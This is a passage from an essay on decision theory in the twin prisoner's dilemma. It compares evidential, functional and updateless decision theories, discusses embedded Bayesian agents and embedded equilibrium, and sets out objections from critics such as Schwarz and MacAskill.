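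There are two exceptions. First, if the agent is certain what she will do, she gives the other act a probability of zero. Probabilities conditional on that act are then undefined, so EDT needs a further rule to evaluate it. Second, the agent's program may include a small chance of acting at random, and she may know which act it favours. If she did the opposite, she would attribute it to her own random draw, which is no evidence about what a copy with a separate source of randomness will do. EDT would then recommend defecting, although it would still recommend cooperating if both copies used the same random numbers.

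For players who are merely similar, the evidential theorist has to look at why their choices are linked. Oesterheld discusses a case from Yudkowsky in which a gene makes people enjoy chewing gum and also makes them more likely to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89 percent of those who chew die, compared with 99 percent of those who don't, and for everyone else the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Critics of EDT say it implies people should avoid gum, since chewing is a sign of having the gene.

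Oesterheld replies that the gene probably works by making people want gum. If someone reads the research and gives up gum because of an evidential calculation, her reason for abstaining does not come from the gene, so her abstinence is no evidence that she lacks it. In the twins' dilemma, however, the two players share the calculation. An evidential theorist can therefore chew gum and still cooperate with her copy.

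This is a good answer to the gum case, but it supports cooperation only if the players share the later stages of their reasoning as well as their initial inclinations. If the agent can foresee where that reasoning will end, she will again learn little from her final choice.

The same focus on reasons limits whose behaviour an agent's choice is evidence about. If someone cooperates because of an argument about similarity, her choice is no evidence about people who have never heard the argument or who dismiss it. She also cannot make an exception for herself. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Every other player has the same selfish reason to exempt herself. If Dennis acts on his reason, he should expect the others to act on theirs, and then everyone defects.

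### Agents that predict their own actions

The threshold formula requires a value for p, but an agent may not know how similar it is to the agent it faces. Some researchers give agents a similarity score. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead describes agents that infer the similarity from experience.

A standard Bayesian learning agent has a range of hypotheses about its environment and updates them on what it observes, but it doesn't try to predict its own actions. Embedded Bayesian agents, as Meulemans and colleagues call them, have hypotheses about whole universes that generate both the agent's actions and its observations, so they update on both. If an embedded agent cooperates, it gives more weight to universes in which it is the kind of agent that cooperates, and in some of those the other player is running the same policy.

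In the repeated games that Meulemans and colleagues study, the players in every possible universe move independently, given what has happened so far. The agent's move is evidence about the other player's move only because the agent is unsure which universe it is in. The agent compares its options by what it should expect to observe given each action, as EDT recommends.

These agents expect others to resemble them because they prefer simple hypotheses. Describing a universe with two unrelated agents takes two programs. If the agents are identical, it takes one program and an instruction to run it twice, so the description of the agents is about half as long. Meulemans and colleagues use a Solomonoff prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. They measure similarity by mutual information, which here means how much can be learned,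 on average, about the rest of the universe from the agent's policy. They prove that it is always positive under this prior, but it may still be too small to make cooperation worthwhile.

Their example of two copies shows how likely each must think it is that the other is identical before it cooperates. The copies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but each cares only about the current round, so neither cooperates out of fear of retaliation. They don't know that they are copies. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being identical to it and 1 − α to the other being an unrelated player, whose policy comes from a broad range of deterministic policies.

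With these payoffs, an agent should cooperate once it is more than 50 percent sure that it faces a copy. This fits the threshold of 0.75 in the table. A copy always matches the agent's choice and an unrelated player matches it half the time, so a 50 percent chance of facing a copy gives a 75 percent chance of a match.

If α, the probability the agents initially give to being copies, is below one half, both start by defecting. In every round they see the other make the same move as they do, which a copy would always do and an unrelated player might not, so they become more confident that they are copies. If their confidence passes 50 percent, they start cooperating and never stop. This happens if α is greater than m/(1 + m), where m is the probability they initially give to an unrelated player defecting forever against a defector. Otherwise they defect forever, even though they are copies.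 If m is 0.1, for example, α needs to be above about 0.09 for them to cooperate.

### Embedded equilibrium

Once the copies have cooperated for long enough, each is almost certain it will cooperate again. This brings back the problem of evaluating an act with probability zero. Game theorists usually solve it by holding the other player's policy fixed. If the other player would cooperate anyway, defecting yields 3 instead of 2, so mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium.

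Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium differently. If an agent did something it had been certain it would not do, it would conclude that it was in a different universe from the one it had assumed, and it would need to know what the other player does there. Their definition therefore includes a probability distribution over the universes that are possible given how the agents are related. This distribution might reflect, for instance, that someone designed the agents to run the same policy. All the agents know the distribution, and each agent's policy must be the best response when they use it to fill in the missing probabilities.

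For the twins, suppose the agent assigns probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation, ε to mutual defection, and 0 to the other two outcomes. Conditional on defecting, it is certain that the other player defects too, however small ε is. As ε shrinks to zero, the agent becomes certain that both will cooperate, but it still expects a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium.

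If the distribution had treated the two choices as independent, the agent would have expected 3 from defecting, as in the usual analysis. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium for some distribution of this kind. Embedded equilibrium therefore allows cooperation, but whether cooperation is rational depends on which distribution is appropriate. Exact copies running a deterministic program, though, have good reason to rule out outcomes in which their choices differ.

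### What the theorems guarantee

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents eventually play something close to an equilibrium, given four assumptions:

- The agents play the same game forever, see every past move and know their own payoffs.
- Each agent's prior gives some weight to the universe it is really in, including its own behaviour and that of the others.
- Each agent considers every sequence of moves at least slightly possible.
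- Each agent always chooses the policy that is best by evidential standards, given its beliefs.

After enough time, the agents will then, with probability as close to 1 as desired, be playing approximately what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. This means that each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, and that those beliefs are nearly correct about what actually happens. If all the agents also predict the game in the same way, their behaviour is close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

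The second assumption is the hardest to satisfy because each agent must consider hypotheses in which other agents are forming hypotheses about it. Meulemans and colleagues construct idealised agents that satisfy this assumption while considering every computable universe.

These theorems don't guarantee cooperation. Two copies that defect forever because α was too low are also in a subjective embedded equilibrium. The theorems guarantee even less when agents can't see everything the others do and have to learn their own payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in that setting, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent might be convinced that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never try one and find out that it is wrong.

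A causal theorist can accept all these results and still defect. Meulemans and colleagues note that an agent could evaluate its actions causally, without treating them as evidence about which universe it is in. They chose the evidential rule partly because it allows new ways to cooperate and partly because it resembles how current AI models predict what comes next. The theorems therefore describe how evidential agents behave but don't show that agents should reason that way.

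Cooperation doesn't show that an agent is evidential, either. Meulemans and colleagues also consider a standard Bayesian agent that thinks the environment might copy its moves. Two such agents can learn to cooperate under almost the same condition on α, because each comes to believe that its own cooperation causes the other's. That belief is false, but nothing they observe while cooperating contradicts it. Functional decision theory supports cooperation without this mistake, but Meulemans and colleagues left it out of their analysis because it is hard to formalise for sequences of decisions.

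## Functional decision theory: choosing the output of a shared procedure

An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) regards her act and her copy's act as results of the same computation and asks which result would be best. She therefore cooperates with her copy, but not because her act causes the copy's act or is evidence of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an advanced-AI research group, set out an earlier version of this idea in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). He started from a challenge Nozick had put to people who take one box in Newcomb's problem. In cases like the chewing-gum gene, people usually think one should ignore the bad news an act brings and do what is better with or without the gene. Taking both boxes also brings bad news about something already settled, so one-boxers need a reason to treat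 it differently.

Yudkowsky pointed out that even a CDT agent treats the two cases differently if she can commit early enough. Before the predictor examines her, she would commit to taking one box, because this would cause the predictor to put the million in it. She would see no point in committing to give up gum, because that would not change her genes. He concluded that the two problems differ in structure, and to show how, he extended causal diagrams to include the outputs of computations as well as physical events. He treated the agent's decision as one of these outputs. The resulting theory recommends taking one box, chewing the gum and cooperating in some one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Yudkowsky presented the last result as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality.

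Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that neither standard theory describes an ideal that AI systems could usefully approximate. They recommended further work on choosing whole policies and on reasoning about what would follow if a logical fact were different. FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, depends on the latter. A philosophy journal rejected their paper after Schwarz, a referee, asked for major revisions. In 2020, the *Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which also defends FDT. The theory has few followers among philosophers. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) writes that Levinstein does not hold it, and that probably no other academic decision theorist does either.

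### Two calculators and one sum

If two calculators on opposite sides of the world both compute 6288 + 1048, and both work properly, they will both display 7336, even if their designs differ. Someone who sees one display can therefore be fairly sure what the other shows, though not certain, since a cosmic ray might have struck one of the circuits.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function. When two calculators add the same numbers, for example, both would display something different if the sum were different.

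The two displays would still match if humans had built one calculator and aliens on the far side of the universe, who had discovered arithmetic for themselves, had built the other. So the match doesn't require a common cause, such as the history shared by calculators on Earth.

Ordinary causal influence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, she would have written something else had the display been different. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If the scribe's calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink had she bought a green one instead.

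In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's twin is like the second calculator because she works through the same problem by the same procedure. The gum gene is more like the colour pink, because it may be correlated with chewing gum but does not compute the agent's decision.

### The formal rule

EDT, CDT and FDT all tell an agent to choose the act with the highest expected value. They differ over what she should imagine when she considers an act. Let V be the value of the outcome to her and x be what she has observed. She chooses the act a that maximises

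- E(V | Act = a, Obs = x) under EDT,
- E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x) under CDT, and
- E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) under FDT.

An EDT agent imagines learning that her act is a, and a CDT agent imagines setting her act to a. An FDT agent instead imagines setting the output of her decision function to a and changing everything that depends on this output, including her act.

In the last formula, P is the agent's probability distribution and G is a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it. A CDT agent's graph has arrows only from causes to effects. An FDT agent's graph also has arrows from a mathematical function to the behaviour of any system that computes it.

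The agent can use the formula without circularity, even though she is running the function whose output it mentions. A program can contain an accurate description of itself, as the logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938. The agent also needs only a name for the output, and can leave its value open until she has decided.

Yudkowsky and Soares first considered a more general tool that would take any logical sentence and work out what the agent should believe supposing it were true. They did not know how to define one, so their rule instead requires someone to supply the graph. Much of the criticism of FDT is about where the graph should come from.

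### The twins as a graph

Yudkowsky and Soares draw such a graph for Newcomb's problem. Replacing the prediction with the twin's act gives a graph for the prisoner's dilemma. The output of the function that both twins compute is at the top, with one arrow to the agent's act and another to the twin's act. Each act has an arrow to the agent's payoff. No arrow connects the two acts, because neither twin affects the other.

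The agent evaluates cooperating by setting the top node to "cooperate" and following the arrows. Both twins then cooperate, and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets the node to "defect" instead, both defect, and she gets $1,000. She therefore cooperates.

A CDT agent would set the node for her own act and ignore the arrow leading into it. The twin's act is not downstream of that node, so she would treat it as fixed and defect.

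The FDT agent's reasoning still works if the twins sometimes slip. Suppose each twin has an independent 1 percent chance of doing the opposite of what the function returns. If the function returns "cooperate", the agent gets an average of $990,000 from the other twin's cooperation and $10 from its own rare defections, for a total of $990,010. If it returns "defect", the corresponding amounts are $10,000 and $990, for a total of $10,990.

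In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares argue that the agent controls her own algorithm and therefore her twin's, because it is the same algorithm. An FDT agent does not believe that any signal passes between the rooms, although this may sound like the magical reasoning that Binmore complained about. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if a deterministic agent cannot control the output of her function, she cannot control her own act either, since only one act was ever going to happen. They regard the imagined worlds as tools for making decisions.

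Schwarz thinks that defenders of FDT confuse the question of what would happen if the agent defected with the question of what would happen if FDT recommended defecting. A causal theorist can agree that both twins would defect if FDT recommended it, but deny that the agent should base her decision on the second question. FDT's defenders therefore need an argument that she should. Their main argument is that agents who decide this way end up better off. Schwarz replies that this may be a good reason to build such an agent, but it does not make her action rational.

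### Where FDT and EDT part

An EDT agent cooperates with an exact copy because her cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates too, while an FDT agent cooperates because the copy's act depends on the output she is choosing. The theories differ on what to do when an act would be evidence of something good that does not depend on the agent's decision function.

Yudkowsky and Soares use an example from Soares and Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking her for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and the owner will pay on receiving it, or the house has termites and she will refuse. The letter explains all this. The owner receives it and must decide whether to pay.

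Once she has the letter, paying would be good news because it would mean that she has no termites, while refusing would mean that she has them. An EDT agent compares losing $1,000 if she pays with losing $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays.

However, paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. Let t be the probability that it does. If the owner's function returns "pay", she loses $1,000,000 with probability t, in which case no letter comes, and $1,000 otherwise. If it returns "refuse", she loses $1,000,000 with probability t and nothing otherwise. An FDT agent therefore refuses, and so does a CDT agent, who reasons that her payment can't affect the termites.

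The tickle defence does not help EDT here, because the EDT agent pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. An evidential theorist might instead say that the owner should settle on a response before any letter arrives. At that stage, a plan to pay is no evidence about termites, so she would plan to refuse.

EDT and FDT also disagree about the twins who sometimes slip. An EDT agent who is sure that the shared function returns "cooperate" would attribute her own defection to a random slip. She would therefore value defecting at $991,000 and cooperating at $990,000, and would defect. An FDT agent would still compare $990,010 for cooperating with $10,990 for defecting, and would cooperate.

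### Which function a machine computes

FDT relies on there being a fact about whether two systems compute the same function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) argues that there is no such fact. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator gives the negative of the answer to each sum. If foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators compute the same function in different notations. MacAskill thinks that whether they compute the same function depends entirely on how people interpret the displays.

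A commenter on MacAskill's critique replies that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning here that a fixed translation turns one's outputs into the other's. Similarly, an agent might output "two-box" while a simulation of her outputs "deux boites". She can still compare the result of both taking one box with the result of both taking two. She should use whichever translation is relevant to her problem.

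This seems a good answer for the twins. The rules of the game determine what counts as cooperating in each room. If the twins are copies of one program on the same kind of machine, any interpretation under which one twin computes a certain function also applies to the other. MacAskill's example is a bigger problem when the agent and the predictor are built differently from each other.

He also worries that there may be too many translations. On most accounts, a physical process computes a function if its states can be matched in the right way to the steps of the computation, and the same process can often be matched to many different computations. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. If she supposed that her function returned a different output, she would have to suppose that the economy was different too, although the economy has nothing to do with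 her choice.

Demski agreed that a successful account of computation should not have this consequence, and called the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. He still thinks one is necessary, because whether an organism is suffering seems to him to depend on which computations are going on in it. People who share his view of the mind therefore have a reason to hope for a solution, but they don't yet have one.

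Bentham's Bulldog raises a puzzle about an agent whose opponent is psychologically identical to her until the dilemma begins, and then defects. It seems that she should defect too. But if she defects, the two are running the same algorithm, so she should cooperate, and if she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should defect. This circularity arises only if her final choice helps determine whether the algorithms are the same. For exact copies, the program and its inputs determine this before either chooses. If one exact copy defects, the other will too, and by FDT's standards both have made a mistake.

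### Supposing a false mathematical fact

Even if the twins clearly compute the same function, an FDT agent has to suppose that the function returns an output that it does not return. If a deterministic program cooperates on a given input, the claim that it defects on that input is false in the same way as 6288 + 1048 = 3159. Philosophers call reasoning from such an impossible supposition counterpossible reasoning.

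Schwarz says he knows of no good model for supposing that FDT recommends something it doesn't. When mathematicians argue by contradiction, they suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, and accept everything that follows. But anything follows from a contradiction. By this standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

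MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. He thinks the laws of nature depend on mathematics, so the world he imagines has no atoms or electrons, and nothing in it has any value. This is not what an FDT agent is supposed to imagine when she considers defecting.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. They observe that mathematicians can comfortably reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be contradictory. An FDT agent also has to answer only narrow questions, such as how someone's prediction of her act would change if her function had a different output, and people seem to answer such questions fairly well.

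The comparison with mathematicians fits an agent who has not yet worked out what her function returns, but it is less convincing for one who already knows. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent facing Newcomb's problem will be almost certain in advance that she will take one box. To evaluate taking both, she must still suppose that her function returns an output she is almost certain it cannot return.

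Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain consistent. When she supposes that her function returns "defect", she is presumably still certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, yet those axioms imply that the function returns "cooperate". She would then assign probability 1 to the axioms and 0 to something that follows from them, which breaks the rules of probability. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule that agents should maximise expected value from simpler conditions on preferences and beliefs. According to Schwarz, the theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities remain consistent when she supposes something.

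Demski replied that one can relax those rules. Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to logical claims before they are proved or disproved, keeps many of the advantages of ordinary probabilities without requiring certainty about everything that follows from known facts. But Demski conceded that it had so far produced only a kind of conditional closer in spirit to EDT's. He called defining the right kind "a grave difficulty", which would seem damning if some other theory could avoid it.

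Whether CDT avoids reasoning about impossibilities is disputed. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, Soares points out that any deterministic agent has to imagine some impossibility. But a causal theorist can imagine the agent defecting in a world that began slightly differently, and such a world is possible. FDT requires imagining that the same function returns a different value for the same input, which happens in no possible world.

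Demski at first tried to close this gap by arguing that physics is mathematics, so supposing a different physical event also means supposing a different mathematical fact. Another commenter answered that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still define what happens if its state suddenly changes. Demski agreed and dropped the argument.

Schwarz asks why FDT needs an impossible supposition, since the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who defects in this situation, which may be false but is not contradictory. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They objected that in Newcomb's problem she would also have to imagine the predictor responding as if her actual function behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

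Exact copies are an easier case. The agent can hold fixed that both rooms contain the same program and, without contradiction, compare possible worlds in which that program cooperates with possible worlds in which it defects. A causal theorist will still ask why she should hold fixed that the two programs are the same rather than what her copy does. Removing the logical difficulty therefore does not resolve the disagreement between CDT and FDT.

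### How far the supposition spreads

When someone supposes that an event had gone differently, the change starts at a certain time and place. A function has no time or place, so it is less clear what else an agent should change when she supposes that its output is different. Gary Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) quotes a rule from Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Under this rule, the agent treats her choice as determining every instance of her computation, along with "all instantiations of other computations dependent on that logical computation". To apply the rule, she has to know which other computations depend on hers.

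Schwarz asks whether an agent who imagines FDT recommending defection against a twin should assume that FDT's advice in other situations, such as Newcomb's problem, would stay the same. If not, she might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

Schwarz also describes a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he prefers a miserable life to no life. FDT therefore tells him to have children, even though he already exists and his decision can't affect whether his father had any. Schwarz thinks FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents in this case. FDT links the man's choice to his father's for the same reason that it links an agent's choice to a twin's, so a defender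 of FDT cannot easily reject the first link and keep the second.

MacAskill considers a predictor who does not run or represent the agent's function. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor bases her predictions only on nationality. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory's motivation, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her predictions.

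Several people who commented on his critique thought that taking both boxes was correct in this case, since taking only one doesn't change a person's nationality. Demski thought there might be a weak dependence. Perhaps 10 percent of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this partly explains why they take both boxes. If one of these readers supposes that she takes one box, she might have to suppose that the other readers do too. They might still be too few to change the prediction.

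MacAskill's other complaint is that FDT's advice would change too abruptly. In his example, a simple physical process both inclines people to take one box and causes the million to be there. An FDT agent would regard this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. If the process gradually became more sophisticated until it amounted to a predictor working out what the agent will do, then at some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice to taking one box.

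Some commenters replied that every theory of this kind has abrupt switches. A traveller choosing between two hotels might change her mind when the price of one rises by a cent, but at that point the hotels are almost equally good, so her choice hardly matters. If a process either depends on the agent's function or doesn't, a tiny change in the process could alter the expected value of taking one box by hundreds of thousands of dollars. The reply would work better if dependence came in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the dependence, but they don't explain how to measure this for a process that is only partly like a predictor. Without such a measure, critics can also argue that an FDT agent would defect against a copy whose code differed slightly from her own.

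### Finding the dependencies

Bentham's Bulldog objects that filling the gap with ordinary conditional probabilities would turn FDT into a form of EDT. The agent would ask what to expect if she learned that her function returned "cooperate". Suppose a gene makes people more likely to take both boxes, and a predictor looks only at the gene. Learning that her function returns "one box" would be welcome evidence that she lacks the gene, so she would take one box, but FDT is supposed to recommend taking both.

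Restricting the rule to evidence about other algorithms does not solve this problem. Bentham's Bulldog imagines an algorithm that checks whether someone has a certain lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. An agent whose function returned "don't smoke" would have evidence that the algorithm had not damaged her health. Under the revised rule, she should therefore not smoke, even though her decision does not affect what the algorithm does.

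An FDT agent needs some other way to tell which things depend on her decision function and which are only correlated with it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has shown how to infer causes from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. MacAskill considers the theory, without a solution, "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

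Demski answers that CDT also requires someone to supply a graph, and that logical dependencies may sometimes be easier to discover than causal ones. A robot that repeatedly played against an exact simulation of itself would see the other player match its every move. It might find it easier to conclude that it controlled both players than to work out that they ran on separate, causally independent computers. But Demski admits that existing tests of causation were not designed to find logical dependencies, so they might give the right graph only by accident. The robot would also be wrong if it took this control to be causal. The standard Bayesian agents made that mistake when they learned to cooperate because they thought their environment was copying them.

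In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares acknowledges that researchers can handle many simple cases but have no general algorithm for working out what would follow if a logical fact were different. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to make FDT's advice more acceptable by describing it as keeping the commitments one would have wanted to make in advance. According to its notes, this approach still needs an account of what to suppose about an agent who is similar but not identical. Anyone can draw the graph for exact copies, because the same program receives the same inputs in both rooms, but FDT has no agreed rule for deciding which arrows belong in the graph for other agents.

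## Updateless decision theory: choosing one policy for every copy

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looked best before she had observed anything. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation she might make. Copies that start from the same viewpoint can settle on the same policy even if they later observe different things.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), though not yet under that name, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He posted it on LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky and others were already debating such problems. Yudkowsky had not yet published his timeless decision theory, so Dai combined ideas from the forum with some of his own. Two proposals by academic philosophers resemble UDT: Edward McClennen's "resolute choice", in which agents stick to the plan they preferred at the outset, and Christopher Meacham's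 "cohesive decision theory". Dai thinks Meacham's theory is close to UDT but does not treat the agent as a computation that may run in several places.

### Deciding without updating

Dai describes an AI whose decision algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to an input, X, which contains all its memories and sense data. Dai treats the universe as a program that calls S at one or more points, so if two copies receive the same input, the program calls S twice with the same X. For each possible output, the algorithm works out how the program would run if S returned that output on X, then it picks the output with the best result. If it is unsure which program describes its universe, it considers several, each with a fixed weight.

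Under other theories, an agent revises her probabilities when she learns something and then chooses the act that is best by the revised probabilities. A UDT agent chooses without revising them. This matters in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, an honest being that is very good at predicting people, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

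An agent who updates is now certain of heads, so paying looks like a pure loss. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT agents both refuse, although both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. If her policy is to pay on heads, she ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If her policy is to refuse, she ends up with $100 either way. A UDT agent therefore pays. Omega does not have to be a very good predictor. The possible gain is a hundred times the cost, so she should pay as long as doing so makes Omega more than one percentage point likelier to predict payment.

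A UDT agent can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each ball is drawn, the agent must give the probability that it will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. If the first ball is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so her best answer for the second ball is 4/9. An agent who updates would give the same answer. The UDT agent reaches it without updating. Her answer after seeing a red ball affects her score only in worlds where the first ball was red, so she can ignore the other worlds when choosing it.

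The two kinds of agent can disagree only when a response to one observation also affects worlds where the agent observes something else. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it (2010) says that until an agent learns which copy she is, she should act as if she were all of them.

### Two copies with different labels

In February 2010, Dai described a defect in his original rule. In his example, Omega copies an agent and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

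Under the original rule, the copy with label 1 asks what would follow if S returned A on input 1, which depends on what S would then return on input 2. Suppose it would also return A. By symmetry, if S returned B on input 1, it would return B on input 2 as well. She would then wrongly conclude that the copies will match whatever she does, so she can never win.

Suppose instead that if S returned A on input 1, it would return B on input 2. By symmetry, if it returned B on input 1, it would return A on input 2. Both letters now seem to guarantee $10, so the copy with label 1 might as well choose A. But the copy with label 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

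Dai's solution was to have the agent put her label aside and first choose a whole table of responses. There are four possible tables:

| Response to label 1 | Response to label 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two tables are equally good, so the agent needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first good table on the list. Both copies then select the second table. The copy with label 1 looks up its entry and chooses A, and the copy with label 2 chooses B. If the copy with label 2 had read the list from the bottom up, it would have selected the third table, and both copies would have chosen A. The copies must therefore break ties in the same way, which they will if the search order is part of their shared program.

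McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the corrected theory, UDT1.1, as a formula. The expected utility of a table f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every possible history E of the worlds the agent cares about. M(f, E) is the probability she gives to that history if she implements f, and U(E) is how much she values it. The calculation doesn't depend on her input. She finds the best table once and then only has to look up her response to X.

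Some readers thought the puzzle was too easy to need a new rule, since anyone would match 1 with A and 2 with B. Dai replied that he wanted to know whether an algorithm could find this answer just by considering how its outputs are logically linked, not whether a clever person could find it. His original algorithm could not. If each copy tossed a coin instead, they would choose different letters half the time and average $5 each.

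Choosing one act at a time can fail even when every copy receives the same input. A comment on *CDT EDT UDT* describes a driver whose route has two identical-looking intersections and who cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Turning off at the first is worth 1, turning off at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If his policy is always to turn off, he can be sure he is at the first intersection. Driving on just once would lead him to turn off at the second and get 0 instead of 1, so he sees no reason to change. An agent who compares whole policies sees that always driving on is worth 2. The comment uses this case against combining CDT with beliefs about one's location, an approach much like the one Cooper and colleagues studied.

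Dai's solution works for agents with the same code and the same preferences. He doubted that it would extend to agents who differ in both, and suspected that reasoning about logical links might never be enough to produce a fair outcome between them. One commenter explained that copies are a special case because, before the labels arrive, a single agent's choice of table determines what both copies do. Once they have their labels, it is much less clear how the copy with label 1 could control the copy with label 2. Two strangers could face the same puzzle without having started as one agent.

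### The twins' dilemma as a choice of policy

In the twins' dilemma, both twins receive the same input, so their policy only has to specify one action. A UDT agent compares the policy under which both twins cooperate with the one under which both defect, instead of guessing what her twin will do and finding the best reply. She chooses to cooperate because that policy leaves each twin richer.

Now suppose the doors of the rooms are numbered 1 and 2. There are four policies again, and the twins no longer have to act alike.

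| Room 1 | Room 2 | Twin in room 1 gets | Twin in room 2 gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cooperate | Defect | $0 | $1,001,000 | $500,500 |
| Defect | Cooperate | $1,001,000 | $0 | $500,500 |
| Defect | Defect | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Before she reads the number on her door, an agent who thinks she is equally likely to be in either room prefers the first policy. The twins could choose differently, but they would do worse on average, so the case for cooperating no longer depends on them being unable to do so. When she reads that she is in room 1, she cooperates because that is her policy's response to the number 1.

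A causal theorist can accept every figure in this table. If she could fix the behaviour of both twins before anyone copied her, she would also make them cooperate, because at that point her choice would cause both acts. She disagrees with UDT about whether an agent already in one of the rooms should still act on that earlier comparison.

Choosing a policy also lets agents keep cooperating after hearing news that would make an EDT agent defect, such as the postal worker's prediction in Oesterheld's example. Suppose an honest messenger tells each twin, just before she acts, that the other will cooperate. A UDT agent takes into account that her twin will respond to the same message in the same way. If their policy were to defect on hearing it, both would defect and the message would be false, so an honest messenger could never deliver it. If their policy is to cooperate whatever the messenger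 reports, each gets $1,000,000.

### Conditioning on a policy or supposing it

To evaluate a policy, the agent must work out what would follow if S implemented it. Dai left this step to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which somehow assigns probabilities to logical facts the agent has not proved. He described reasoning under this kind of uncertainty as an open problem.

The agent can fill the gap in two main ways. She can condition on the logical fact that S implements the policy, as if she had learned it, or she can suppose that S implements the policy and ask what would then be different. The two methods can give different answers. For example, someone who learns that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot President Kennedy should conclude that somebody else did, but if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, probably nobody would have.

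Conditioning on one's own choices can lead to strange conclusions. Gary Drescher gave the example of an agent choosing among numbered options, each worth its number in dollars. Suppose option 7 is the best and she considers what would follow if she chose option 6. She knows she always chooses the most valuable option, so it seems to follow that option 6 is worth at least $7.

Dai answered that his algorithm has no step where the agent would draw this conclusion. The algorithm replaces the call to S in the world program with "option 6", runs the rest of the program and finds that the result is $6. Yudkowsky thought this would work if the agent could separate herself cleanly from the rest of the universe. A real agent is part of the universe she is reasoning about, so she would still need a rule to block the inference.

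Dai has said that he originally meant UDT to use conditioning, while Yudkowsky leaned towards supposing, the approach he later took in FDT. More recently, Dai has described himself as confused about the question. Exact copies cooperate under either approach, but the two approaches can lead to different choices when the other agent runs a similar but not identical program.

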